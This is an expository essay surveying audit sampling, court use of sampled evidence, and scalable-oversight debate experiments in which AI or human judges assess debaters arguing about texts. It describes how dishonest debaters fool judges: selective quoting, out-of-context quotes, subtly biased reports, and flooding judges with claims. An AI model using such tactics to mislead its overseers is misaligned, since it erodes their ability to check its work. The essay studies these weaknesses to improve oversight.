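In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials examine random ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop too early when the reported winner actually lost. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe an audit with a 10 percent risk limit in Merced County, California, after an election for mayor in November 2011:

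1. The county scanned all 7,120 paper ballots and listed where each one was stored.
2. Its voting machines couldn't report how they had read individual ballots, so a graduate student, Kai Wang, read the scans with his own software. He found the same winner, with a lead of 192 votes, or 2.7 percent of the ballots.
3. The organizers posted his reading of every ballot online, so that anyone could check that the readings didn't change later.
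4. Each of the four people present then supplied two digits. A public random-number program used these eight digits to choose 198 ballots.
5. The auditors compared the paper ballots with the posted readings. All 198 matched, and the audit stopped.

The stopping rule depends on the winner's lead and on any errors the auditors find. If *m* is the lead as a fraction of all ballots, and *o* is the number of sampled ballots on which an error added one vote to the lead, the auditors can stop after *n* ballots if

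*n* ≥ (4.8 + 1.4*o*) ÷ *m*.

The full rule also covers two-vote errors and errors that made the lead look too small. In Merced, 178 ballots would have been enough with no errors, and 230 with one error.

Auditors can check much less material if they sample small units. Lindeman and Stark say that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. For a presidential election in California, Stark (2023) estimates that one method of checking individual ballots would require examining about 70 ballots, while an audit that checks whole batches would require about 26,700. A judge should therefore sample pages instead of chapters if a page is enough to show the defect. If the defect is a contradiction between two pages, the judge has to sample pairs of pages.

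### Rules for a sampled debate

These audits suggest a way to debate the translation:

1. The debaters agree on a list of all the pages and on what makes a page bad. They argue about which groups of pages deserve separate samples, and the judge decides.
2. The defender commits to an error rate and marks every page good or bad. The marks must add up to the claimed rate.
3. The judge announces the sample size and how many wrong marks the defender may have.
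4. The debaters choose the pages in a public random draw.
5. The challenger says which marks on those pages are wrong, and the judge rules only on the disputed ones.

The marks protect an honest defender, who always passes after marking every page correctly. Suppose the judge will accept an error rate of up to 1 percent, and the defender marks 40 of 10,000 pages as bad. Drawing one of those 40 doesn't count against the defender, who has already admitted that it is bad. If the true error rate is above 1 percent, more than 60 pages must have the wrong mark. A sample of 498 pages will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

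The challenger also saves the judge work. If the challenger disputes five marks, the judge reads five pages instead of 498. This works only if the challenger can recognize a bad page.

Sampling each group separately matters because a good average can hide a bad section. If the translation has 80 bad pages and all of them are in the 500 pages of budget debates, only 0.8 percent of all pages are bad, but 16 percent of the budget pages are. A sample of 60 budget pages would almost certainly reveal this. The PCAOB also uses a sample of 60 in an example of testing whether a company's staff follow its procedures. If the auditor finds no lapses in the 60 items, they may conclude that the lapse rate is probably no more than 5 percent.

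If the challenger already knows of some bad pages, the judge can rule on those separately, count each one once, and draw the random sample from the rest. Election auditors also combine random samples with deliberately chosen batches, and *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a rigorous way to do it.

### How each side could cheat

| Who cheats | How | What blocks it |
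|---|---|---|
| Defender | Corrects the sampled pages before the judge sees them | The defender gives the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the pages and marks before the draw |
| Defender | Leaves bad pages off the list | The judge compares the list with an independent record |
| Defender | Says a sampled page is missing | The judge counts it as bad |
| Either | Tries to control the draw | Both debaters supply sealed digits for the random-number program |
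| Either | Asks for a larger sample after an unlucky draw | The judge sets the stopping rule beforehand |
| Challenger | Disputes every page to wear out the judge | The challenger loses points for each failed dispute |
| Challenger | Searches the sample for a group that looks bad by chance | The debaters settle the groups before the draw |

An incomplete list is especially dangerous because even a perfect sample from it won't reveal what is missing. The PCAOB points out that auditors can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones. They can instead sample shipping documents and check whether each has a matching recorded sale. For the translation, the judge could pick random dates from the parliament's calendar and ask for the pages from those days.

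No sampling rule helps if the judge can't recognize a bad page. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and it would remain even if the judge read all 10,000 pages.

### Checking an average without an opponent

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (September 2026), Couteau, Melissaris and Paris apply similar ideas to claims about AI models. The prover is usually the model's owner, and the verifier is an auditor. The prover makes a claim about the average of a yes-or-no rule over the inputs the model might receive, such as the share of its answers that are harmful. Many measures of accuracy and fairness can be calculated from one or more such averages.

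The verifier should usually accept a claim that is close enough to the true average and reject one that is too far off. If *g* is the gap between these two limits, the verifier has to evaluate a number of answers proportional to 1/*g*, and the prover a number proportional to 1/*g*². For a gap of one percentage point, that is on the order of 100 evaluations for the verifier and 10,000 for the prover.

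In the simplest version, the verifier picks about 10,000 inputs, and the prover reports a verdict on the model's answer to each. The verifier checks that the average of these verdicts is close to the claim, then evaluates a random selection of about 100 answers. Estimating the average alone would take the verifier roughly 10,000 evaluations, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Catching a lie takes far fewer, because the prover must give false verdicts on at least 100 of the 10,000 answers to shift the average by one percentage point. The verifier has a 63 percent chance of finding one of these in 100 checks and a 95 percent chance in 299. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for a margin of error *g* (0.01 here), no protocol can use fewer than 1/*g* evaluations by the verifier or 1/*g*² by the two sides together, apart from constant factors.

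If the inputs must come from real users, the verifier still has to collect about 10,000 of them. If a public program can generate the inputs, a lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model can determine which ones to use. The owner then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results. Each auditor must keep its choice of spot checks secret until the owner has committed to the verdicts. The result applies only to the generated inputs, which may not resemble what real users ask.

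Honest disagreement between the owner and the verifier limits this method. If they would give different yes-or-no verdicts on 3 percent of answers, the protocol can only distinguish error rates that differ by more than 6 percentage points, so it could not tell a rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. A debate over the disputed answers might resolve some of these disagreements, but this protocol has no opponent to argue with the owner.

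A verifier can also check properties other than averages this way. In *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023) designed protocols that do this for a broad class of properties, even when some items matter more than others and the verifier doesn't know which ones. For *n* items, the verifier may need to read only about √*n* of them, but it may accept an input that narrowly lacks the property.

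### Sampled evidence in court

The US Supreme Court accepted sampled evidence in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at an Iowa pork plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The company had not recorded this time. According to Justia's summary of the case, an expert timed workers on video and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. The workers' side added these averages to each person's timesheet to show who had worked more than 40 hours a week, and the jury awarded about $2.9 million.

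The Court upheld the award because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual lawsuit. As Akin Gump's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) explains, the Court held that whether a sample can be used depends on its purpose and the type of claim. An average doesn't show which workers were underpaid, and the Court left open how to keep those who were owed nothing from sharing in the award.

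In 2014, the California Supreme Court rejected a much weaker sample in *Duran v. U.S. Bank*, a case about overtime for 260 loan officers. The trial judge had heard evidence about 21 of them and concluded that the bank owed overtime to all 260. Gibson Dunn (2014) reports that the Supreme Court found the sample too small and not random, with a 43.3 percent margin of error in the estimate of overtime hours. According to Class Defense Blog's *California Supreme Court rejects exceptionally poor sampling method* (2014), two of the employees selected had left the case at the request of the plaintiffs' lawyers. They had worked mainly in outside sales, which would have helped the bank's defense.

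The trial judge had also refused to let the bank present evidence about employees outside the sample. A similar restriction makes sense in a debate about an error rate, because one more hand-picked example barely changes the estimate. But the judge had reached a conclusion about every employee, which a single counterexample could have disproved.

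## Debate experiments on stories the judge cannot read

A random sample can test a claim about an average, but to show most other flaws, a debater has to choose which passages the judge reads. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether a judge can find the truth from passages chosen by two opposing debaters. Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, written by people who had read the whole text. Many of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The later experiments use only the hard questions, which readers with unlimited time got right but most people got wrong after skimming the text for 45 seconds.

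### Two early failures

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could open the story during that time, and clicking an excerpt took them to its place in the text.

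The judges answered some questions with only the story, some with the story and excerpts, and some with the story, excerpts and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and excerpts, which showed them where to look. Adding the arguments did not help. In a later survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a second round in which writers attacked the opposing argument. The judges were the best 16 from a trial of 32, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8 percent of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8 percent with the arguments added, and 72.2 percent with the counter-arguments as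 well. The differences were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that rebuttal helped.

### Debaters from a university team

The 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues was the first in the series whose results favored debate. This time the judges could not read the story themselves, and most of the debaters came from a university team. The researchers also dropped any question that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, so that a single quote would seldom settle a debate.

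Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates, compared with 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 percent, because some of the questions were flawed. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. By the end, debaters had shown the judge 3.5 percent of the story (about 970 characters, or fewer than 200 words), while consultants had shown 5.8 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed less evidence because a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has the whole story fails to refute it. Dishonest consultants, who faced no opponent, fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

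After a debate, judges scored only slightly better on average than if they had given each answer a 50 percent chance and stopped at once. Doing that would have scored −1 under the logarithmic rule, while judges averaged −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy. Judges were usually right after a debate, but they were sometimes confidently wrong, which the rule penalizes heavily.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted, compared with 3 percent for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only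 74 percent when it argued for the right one.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. The debates began in February 2023, but the researchers did not add consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in the meantime.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had excerpts chosen by both sides, while Michael and colleagues tested whether hearing two sides helped more than hearing one. Both findings could be true if the main benefit of a debate is that someone looks for evidence on each side.

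### More persuasive models

AI debaters did better a year later. In the experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with some help. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second model, which had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges included both AI models and people, and the main test with people collected 953 judgments from 21 of them on 47 questions. With the strongest experts, the judges gave the right answer this often:

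| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

(The last figure for people comes from the original tests of the QuALITY questions, not from the same judges.)

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill, then had each model debate a copy of itself. The more persuasive models led the judge to the right answer more often. Skill helped both sides, but it helped the honest side more. With consultants, the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for training, because a developer can reward a debater for winning without knowing which answer is right.

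The AI judge's accuracy in consultancy is a weaker baseline than it looks. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time, and Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge agreed about 90 percent of the time. Almost any procedure that presented both answers would therefore have beaten it.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a judge they had trained to be less agreeable. They also trained a small model to win debates, and this raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training it to win as a consultant had no clear effect on accuracy. To find out why debate helps, they added two versions of consultancy in which each answer has its own consultant:

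| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The main difference between two consultants read together and two debaters is that the consultants never see each other's speeches. The chance to reply therefore accounts for at most about 2 points of debate's 9-point lead over a single consultant. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, also did as well as two-round debates. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that extra rounds did not make their AI judges more accurate.

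Replies may matter more when the judge is weak and the debaters have learned to use them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened the judge and let the first debater answer the critic in a third speech. The weakened judge was then nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been after two speeches.

### What a verified quote can establish

In these experiments, the judge depends on software to tell real quotes from invented ones. The version used by Khan and colleagues checks whether a quote appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quote as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

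This check has a large effect. When Khan and colleagues let debaters argue without quotes, an AI judge became less accurate, because the dishonest debater could invent events to support the wrong answer. The judge was most accurate when debaters supplied only quotes. Adding arguments lowered its accuracy, since they let the dishonest debater explain the evidence away. Most of the benefit seems to come from pointing the judge to the text, as with the excerpts that Parrish and colleagues gave their judges.

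A match proves only that the words are in the story. From the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain had sold the ship", a debater could quote "the captain had sold the ship" and the software would verify it. Because the software ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a character's question as a statement. A match also doesn't show whether the speaker was lying or joking, or whether a later chapter shows the speaker was mistaken.

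Even a fair quote can support both the right and the wrong answer. One question in the two-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer argued that this is just what bounty hunters would want. The honest writer answered that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quote can prove because it is a claim about the whole story.

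The software also can't detect what a debater leaves out. In the consultancies that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the consultant quoted lines that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Questioning often failed to reveal the omitted lines, and the judge couldn't tell a consultant who was hiding evidence from one who had none to hide. An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing lines, but only if such lines exist. In 26 percent of the debates that people misjudged, Khan and colleagues thought the right answer was hard to show with quotes.

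For the novel in which a husband dies in both 1911 and 1913, the software would confirm that both dates are in the book, but it would not show whether another chapter explains the discrepancy.

### When the judge can see everything

Critics say these experiments make debate look better than it is by hiding the story from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four AI models of varying strength.

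When the text was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was with no help, but all four judges did better reading the text themselves than they did with debate. When nothing was hidden, debate's advantage mostly disappeared. Kenton and colleagues considered two judges the most informative on the text-only questions, because they were weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. One gained a little from debate, and the other showed no clear gain. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues had found much the same in earlier trials, where debate beat simpler ways of questioning a model on only one of ten sets of questions.

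Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, including those where nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They found a more useful advantage in cases where the expert had picked the answer it believed. Judges noticed a wrong pick much more often when the expert faced an opponent than when it was a lone consultant, but they were also somewhat more likely to reject its right answers.

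Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, repeat the criticism that most positive findings come from experiments that create an artificial barrier by denying the judge the reference material. They argue that a judge who lacks a document is a poor stand-in for a judge who lacks ability, because someone with all the facts can still fall for an argument too sophisticated to follow. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also cites the objection and reports results in line with those of Kenton and colleagues.

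Jiang and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which two models that disagree look for the crux, the claim or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they agree, the judge checks the answer they settled on, and if they don't, the judge has a narrower question to decide. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this procedure and 49.2 percent with debate. The experiment was designed for cases where the two models start with different answers and one of them is right. A judge who guessed between the two answers would then be right about half the time, so debate seems not to have helped these judges.

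But the procedure assumes that both models are looking for the truth, and Jiang and colleagues say that it is as vulnerable as debate if one of them is not, so it would be risky to use when the defender wants to hide a flaw. It also begins with a disagreement. If neither model has noticed the two dates in the novel, they will agree from the start that the book is consistent. In a debate, one of them has to argue that it isn't, which gives it a reason to search.

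In Elasky's tests, debate sometimes helped a judge who could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so debate can be useful even when no text is hidden from the judge.

### Text that is too long to read

Supporters of these experiments can reply that a long artifact is hidden from the judge in practice. The experiments had to bar judges from reading the QuALITY stories, because a person could read one in 20 minutes at 250 words a minute, but most of a 100,000-word novel would stay hidden without such a rule.

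AI judges have a similar problem, though a less severe one. *XL-DocBench* (2026) tested models on questions about very long documents. Models that read the documents directly became less accurate as the documents got longer, even if they could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. They still had to pick out the relevant pages and ignore the rest, so having the whole text was not enough.

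The reply has limits, because a judge who can't read a whole novel can still open it at any page. Reading the paragraphs around a doubtful quote would immediately expose the trick with the captain and the ship. A judge can also search the text. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) found that a strong AI agent with a single book could already find the passages it needed to answer questions, so organizing the book in advance added nothing. That changed when the collection of books became too large to navigate. Searching is also easiest when the judge knows what to look for. A judge would have no particular reason to search for the husband's name unless a challenger had made the charge about him.

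The early experiments by Parrish and colleagues may resemble this situation more closely than the later ones. Judges had 90 seconds, enough to read about 375 words, or 7.5 percent of a typical story, but they could choose which parts to read. The excerpts helped them, but the arguments did not. However, the arguments were short, and the judges could not question the writers.

The reply also doesn't help a judge who lacks expertise. Access to every line of a drone's source code does little to help someone who can't follow it. For gaps in expertise, the mixed results of Kenton and colleagues are more relevant than the success on QuALITY. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the core difficulty of this research is designing studies that imitate the gap between people and much more capable AI systems.

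### How far this applies to flaws in a whole work

The experiments support one part of the case for debate. Opposed debaters can lead a judge to the truth about a text by quoting very little of it, even when the answer depends on more than a sentence or two. Two hundred words are more than enough, for example, to quote two conflicting dates.

These experiments don't show whether debaters could find those dates themselves, because the debaters could read the whole story in one sitting and the question told them what to look for. A debater explaining why a family is traveling can concentrate on the scenes about the journey, but a challenger asked whether a novel contradicts itself must first find a possible contradiction. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question how well their approach would work when the debaters need a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature.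 There appear to be no published experiments in which debaters argued about a whole book or a large collection of documents. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which looks for better debating strategies, again uses QuALITY with a judge who can't see the text.

Having two set answers also made the debates more balanced than a dispute about a flaw would be. Each answer was a definite claim about the story, so each side could look for lines to support it. The researchers chose wrong answers that were plausible, so even the dishonest debater usually had something to quote. In a debate about whether a novel is consistent, an honest defender has no such lines and can only answer each charge. The judge then has to decide how much weight to give a challenger who keeps making new charges.

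The questions also had unusually clear answers, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. This makes accuracy measurable, but it removes the disputes that make many flaws hard to judge, such as whether the son in the novel is meant to misremember his father's death. None of the experiments included a question about whether the story as a whole held together.

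These experiments also did not test the narrowing that is supposed to make debate work on very large artifacts. Khan and colleagues point out that the judge in the original proposal has to settle only one small part of a dispute, while their judges read the entire transcript and weighed everything in it. That was practical for a 900-word transcript about a short story. No experiment on QuALITY has had debaters play anything like the halving game for the clinic's budget.

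## How many excerpts a judge can combine into one verdict

To disprove the claim that a daughter narrates most of a 41-chapter novel, a challenger has to show the judge 21 chapters with other narrators. Each chapter is easy to check, but the judge must also keep count, remember which chapters the defender disputed and notice if the challenger shows the same chapter twice. In a dispute about code, a challenger who can run the program and show it failing avoids this problem, but there is no equivalent test for a novel. When the debaters can't shorten such a dispute by halving, the verdict depends on how well the judge combines many pieces of evidence.

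### Mistakes with only a few excerpts

Judges make mistakes even when they have little to combine. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of about two dozen wrong verdicts in their debates about short stories, where a typical judge saw fewer than 200 words of quotes. In 38 percent of these cases, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 46 percent, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In a third, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. Some cases had more than one of these causes.

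Better habits would prevent some of these mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round before they stop. Some judges were much better than others, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. The missing evidence is more worrying for large artifacts. These debaters had read the whole story and needed only a few quotes, whereas a debater who needs 21 excerpts has many more chances to leave one out.

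### Contradictions planted in long stories

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* tests whether an AI judge can connect two distant passages. The researchers inserted pairs of contradictory statements into AI-written stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. One statement was always near the end, and the other was up to 101,000 words earlier. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge caught 93 percent of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53 percent in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

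The inserted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the stronger judge might still miss subtler contradictions. It also raised false alarms when the researchers inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements. It reported 25 percent of the pairs as the type of contradiction under test and 79 percent as an error of some kind. Most of these errors were shifts in style, which were reasonable to report because the statements had been added to an existing story.

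Listing many problems may be harder for an AI judge than finding one. In an earlier check, the researchers had an AI judge read complete stories and report every contradiction. It reported an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000, only two and a half times as many in stories five times as long. The researchers think the judge could not list everything wrong with a text that long.

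The more charges a challenger makes, the more likely a judge is to reject a sound novel by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly upholds a quarter of all false charges, and one upheld charge is enough to reject the novel. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a challenger who makes ten false charges against a sound novel will win about 94 percent of the time.

### Fifty-seven rules at once

AI judges may also assess an item differently when it is part of a long list. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six AI models judge whether 500 conversations between people and chatbots broke any of 57 rules from a document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The models checked each conversation against the rules one at a time and also all together.

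In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules.

If breaking one rule counts as breaking the whole set, the two methods should agree. They disagreed in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules, depending on the model, and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. The models could add up their own findings. When they had to write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict nearly always matched. But they judged most of the individual rules more leniently when they saw the full list.

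This leniency is not always a mistake, because it can be right to read one rule in the light of others, and the experiment had no answer key to show which verdicts were correct. False alarms would also cause some of the disagreement. A judge with a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a violation in each check would find at least one in 57 separate checks about 68 percent of the time. A judge may therefore excuse a real flaw when considering 57 charges together, or condemn a sound artifact when considering them separately.

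Telling the models to go through the rules one by one made three of the six more consistent and two less consistent. Liao and colleagues had more success when they trained a judge to be consistent and when they rewrote the rules to state how they interact.

### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people and several AI models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three speeches of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half the people to begin with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

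| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for people in consultancies could be due to chance. Debate helped people, but they were still wrong about 42 percent of the time, much more often than the judges in Michael and colleagues' study. Those judges could rely on verified quotes and usually had no opinion about the story beforehand. Here, the debaters had no hidden text to quote, and many judges had to change their minds.

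People's confidence after a debate helped indicate when they might be wrong. When they rated it at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75 percent of the time. But only 28 percent of their judgments were that confident, so relying on those alone would leave most questions undecided.

### Misleading a judge with true excerpts

A judge can reach a false conclusion from genuine evidence. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a trial in which several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages to all of them, believing that each would become as ill as the lead plaintiff, who was very sick. In fact, the disease varies from person to person, but the defense called no witness to explain this.

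Selective evidence can mislead AI models too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65 percent of unsupported claims after seeing only true fragments. Neither majority voting nor a reviewing judge brought the acceptance rate below 50 percent.

In a debate, the opponent can counter selective evidence by supplying what is missing. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites an economic model of a trial in which the jury naively treats the evidence as a random sample. In the model, when both sides produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information. The asbestos trial went wrong because one side did not supply what was missing. According to materials from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), in some courts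 a party who misleads by quoting part of a statement can't object when the other side introduces the rest.

A debater can also choose excerpts for a purpose unrelated to the verdict. Suppose a codebase is sound and its defender always picks examples from modules written by one supplier. The judge correctly approves the codebase but ends up thinking too highly of that supplier. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyze this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater reports a probability at each step of a calculation, and the opponent can successfully object only if a report is too far off. The debater can therefore shift every report slightly in a chosen direction and still win. Each report reveals a little about some hidden matter, and the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

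Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This limits the tactic but gives the judge more to check. Their result is about what else a judge learns during a debate that ends correctly, so it is not evidence that selection leads to wrong verdicts.

A challenger can also mislead by presenting too much. It could list 50 odd but harmless lines from a million-line codebase, and the judge might conclude that so many oddities must mean there is a real flaw. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found signs that volume is persuasive in itself. People in their experiments rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters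 did, and it still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had spent about eight hours practicing with it and studying its replies.

The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experimental groups, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

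The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies that coached debaters made only about five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. These conversations also had no opponent to correct false claims. Equal word limits in a debate would stop one side from writing more, but a debater can often make a misleading point in ten words that takes 50 to answer. Limiting the number of charges would help, but it might exclude a flaw that takes many excerpts to show.

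### Summaries that the other side can check

Courts often decide cases with more documents than anyone can read aloud. *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove what a large collection of records contains, but the other parties must have a chance to examine the originals. *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules of Evidence Leave Much Uncertain*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, gives the example of a chart that replaces hundreds of bank records. The chart traces the proceeds of a fraud through dozens of accounts and shows that each defendant received a fifth of the money.

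A challenger could do the same for the 41-chapter novel with a one-page list of who narrates each chapter. The defender compares the list with the book and disputes any wrong entries. The judge opens only the disputed chapters, then counts the entries.

This moves most of the work to the debaters, and it fails if the opponent doesn't check carefully. A summary can also hide questionable decisions. If the daughter narrates half of chapter 9, the challenger might list the whole chapter under another narrator without comment. A related difficulty arises in Lowenstein Sandler's example, where a lawyer could present the chart either as evidence or as an illustrative aid, meant only to help the jury understand other evidence. In a debate, the judge could require each entry to state a fact that the opponent can check, and let the debaters argue its significance in their speeches.

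Research on real juries gives some reason to think people can cope with a great deal of evidence. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, studied 160 trials and asked the judges about each case. Judge and jury did not agree on the verdict significantly more or less often when there was more information or the evidence was more complex. If large amounts of evidence regularly overwhelmed jurors, agreement should have been lower in the more complex cases. Hans reports that an earlier study found agreement in 78 percent of trials.

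Agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, because judges can misunderstand complex evidence too. Hans also describes a review in which the sociologist Richard Lempert considered the verdicts in 11 of 13 complex trials highly or moderately defensible. He blamed problems with the others mainly on the lawyers' strategy and confusing instructions. But jurors listen to the evidence at length and discuss it together. Someone who has to judge hundreds of AI-written pull requests can't spend that long on each.

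### Deciding one fact at a time

Some courts have jurors answer specific questions on a *special verdict form* instead of only saying who wins. Heuer and Penrod found that these forms helped jurors more than other measures did, including having the judge summarize the evidence. Letting jurors ask witnesses written questions also helped in complex cases.

In a debate, the judge could record a finding after each excerpt, such as "the neighbor narrates chapter 12", and base the final verdict on these findings instead of having to remember every excerpt. The findings must be facts rather than judgments of whether each excerpt is flawed, because a flaw that spans the whole work isn't visible in any single excerpt.

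The reliability of this verdict depends on how many findings the judge can get wrong without changing it. Suppose the judge is right about each narrator 95 percent of the time, mistakes are independent, and the daughter in fact narrates only a minority of the chapters. If the challenger shows exactly 21 chapters with other narrators, the judge must be right about all of them, and the chance of that is only 34 percent. If the challenger can show 30, the judge can be wrong about nine and still reach the right verdict, so the verdict is almost certain to be right. The extra excerpts take more time, but they make a wrong verdict much less likely.

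Badly worded questions can do harm. In one trial Lempert reviewed, about polluted groundwater, the jury asked the judge to explain a question on the form. The judge's explanation was confusing, and the jurors misunderstood the question. They gave inconsistent answers, and their decision was overturned.

### More than one judge

Several judges can catch things that one would miss, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined people's answers to estimate how small groups would have voted. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result for people in any of the experiments.

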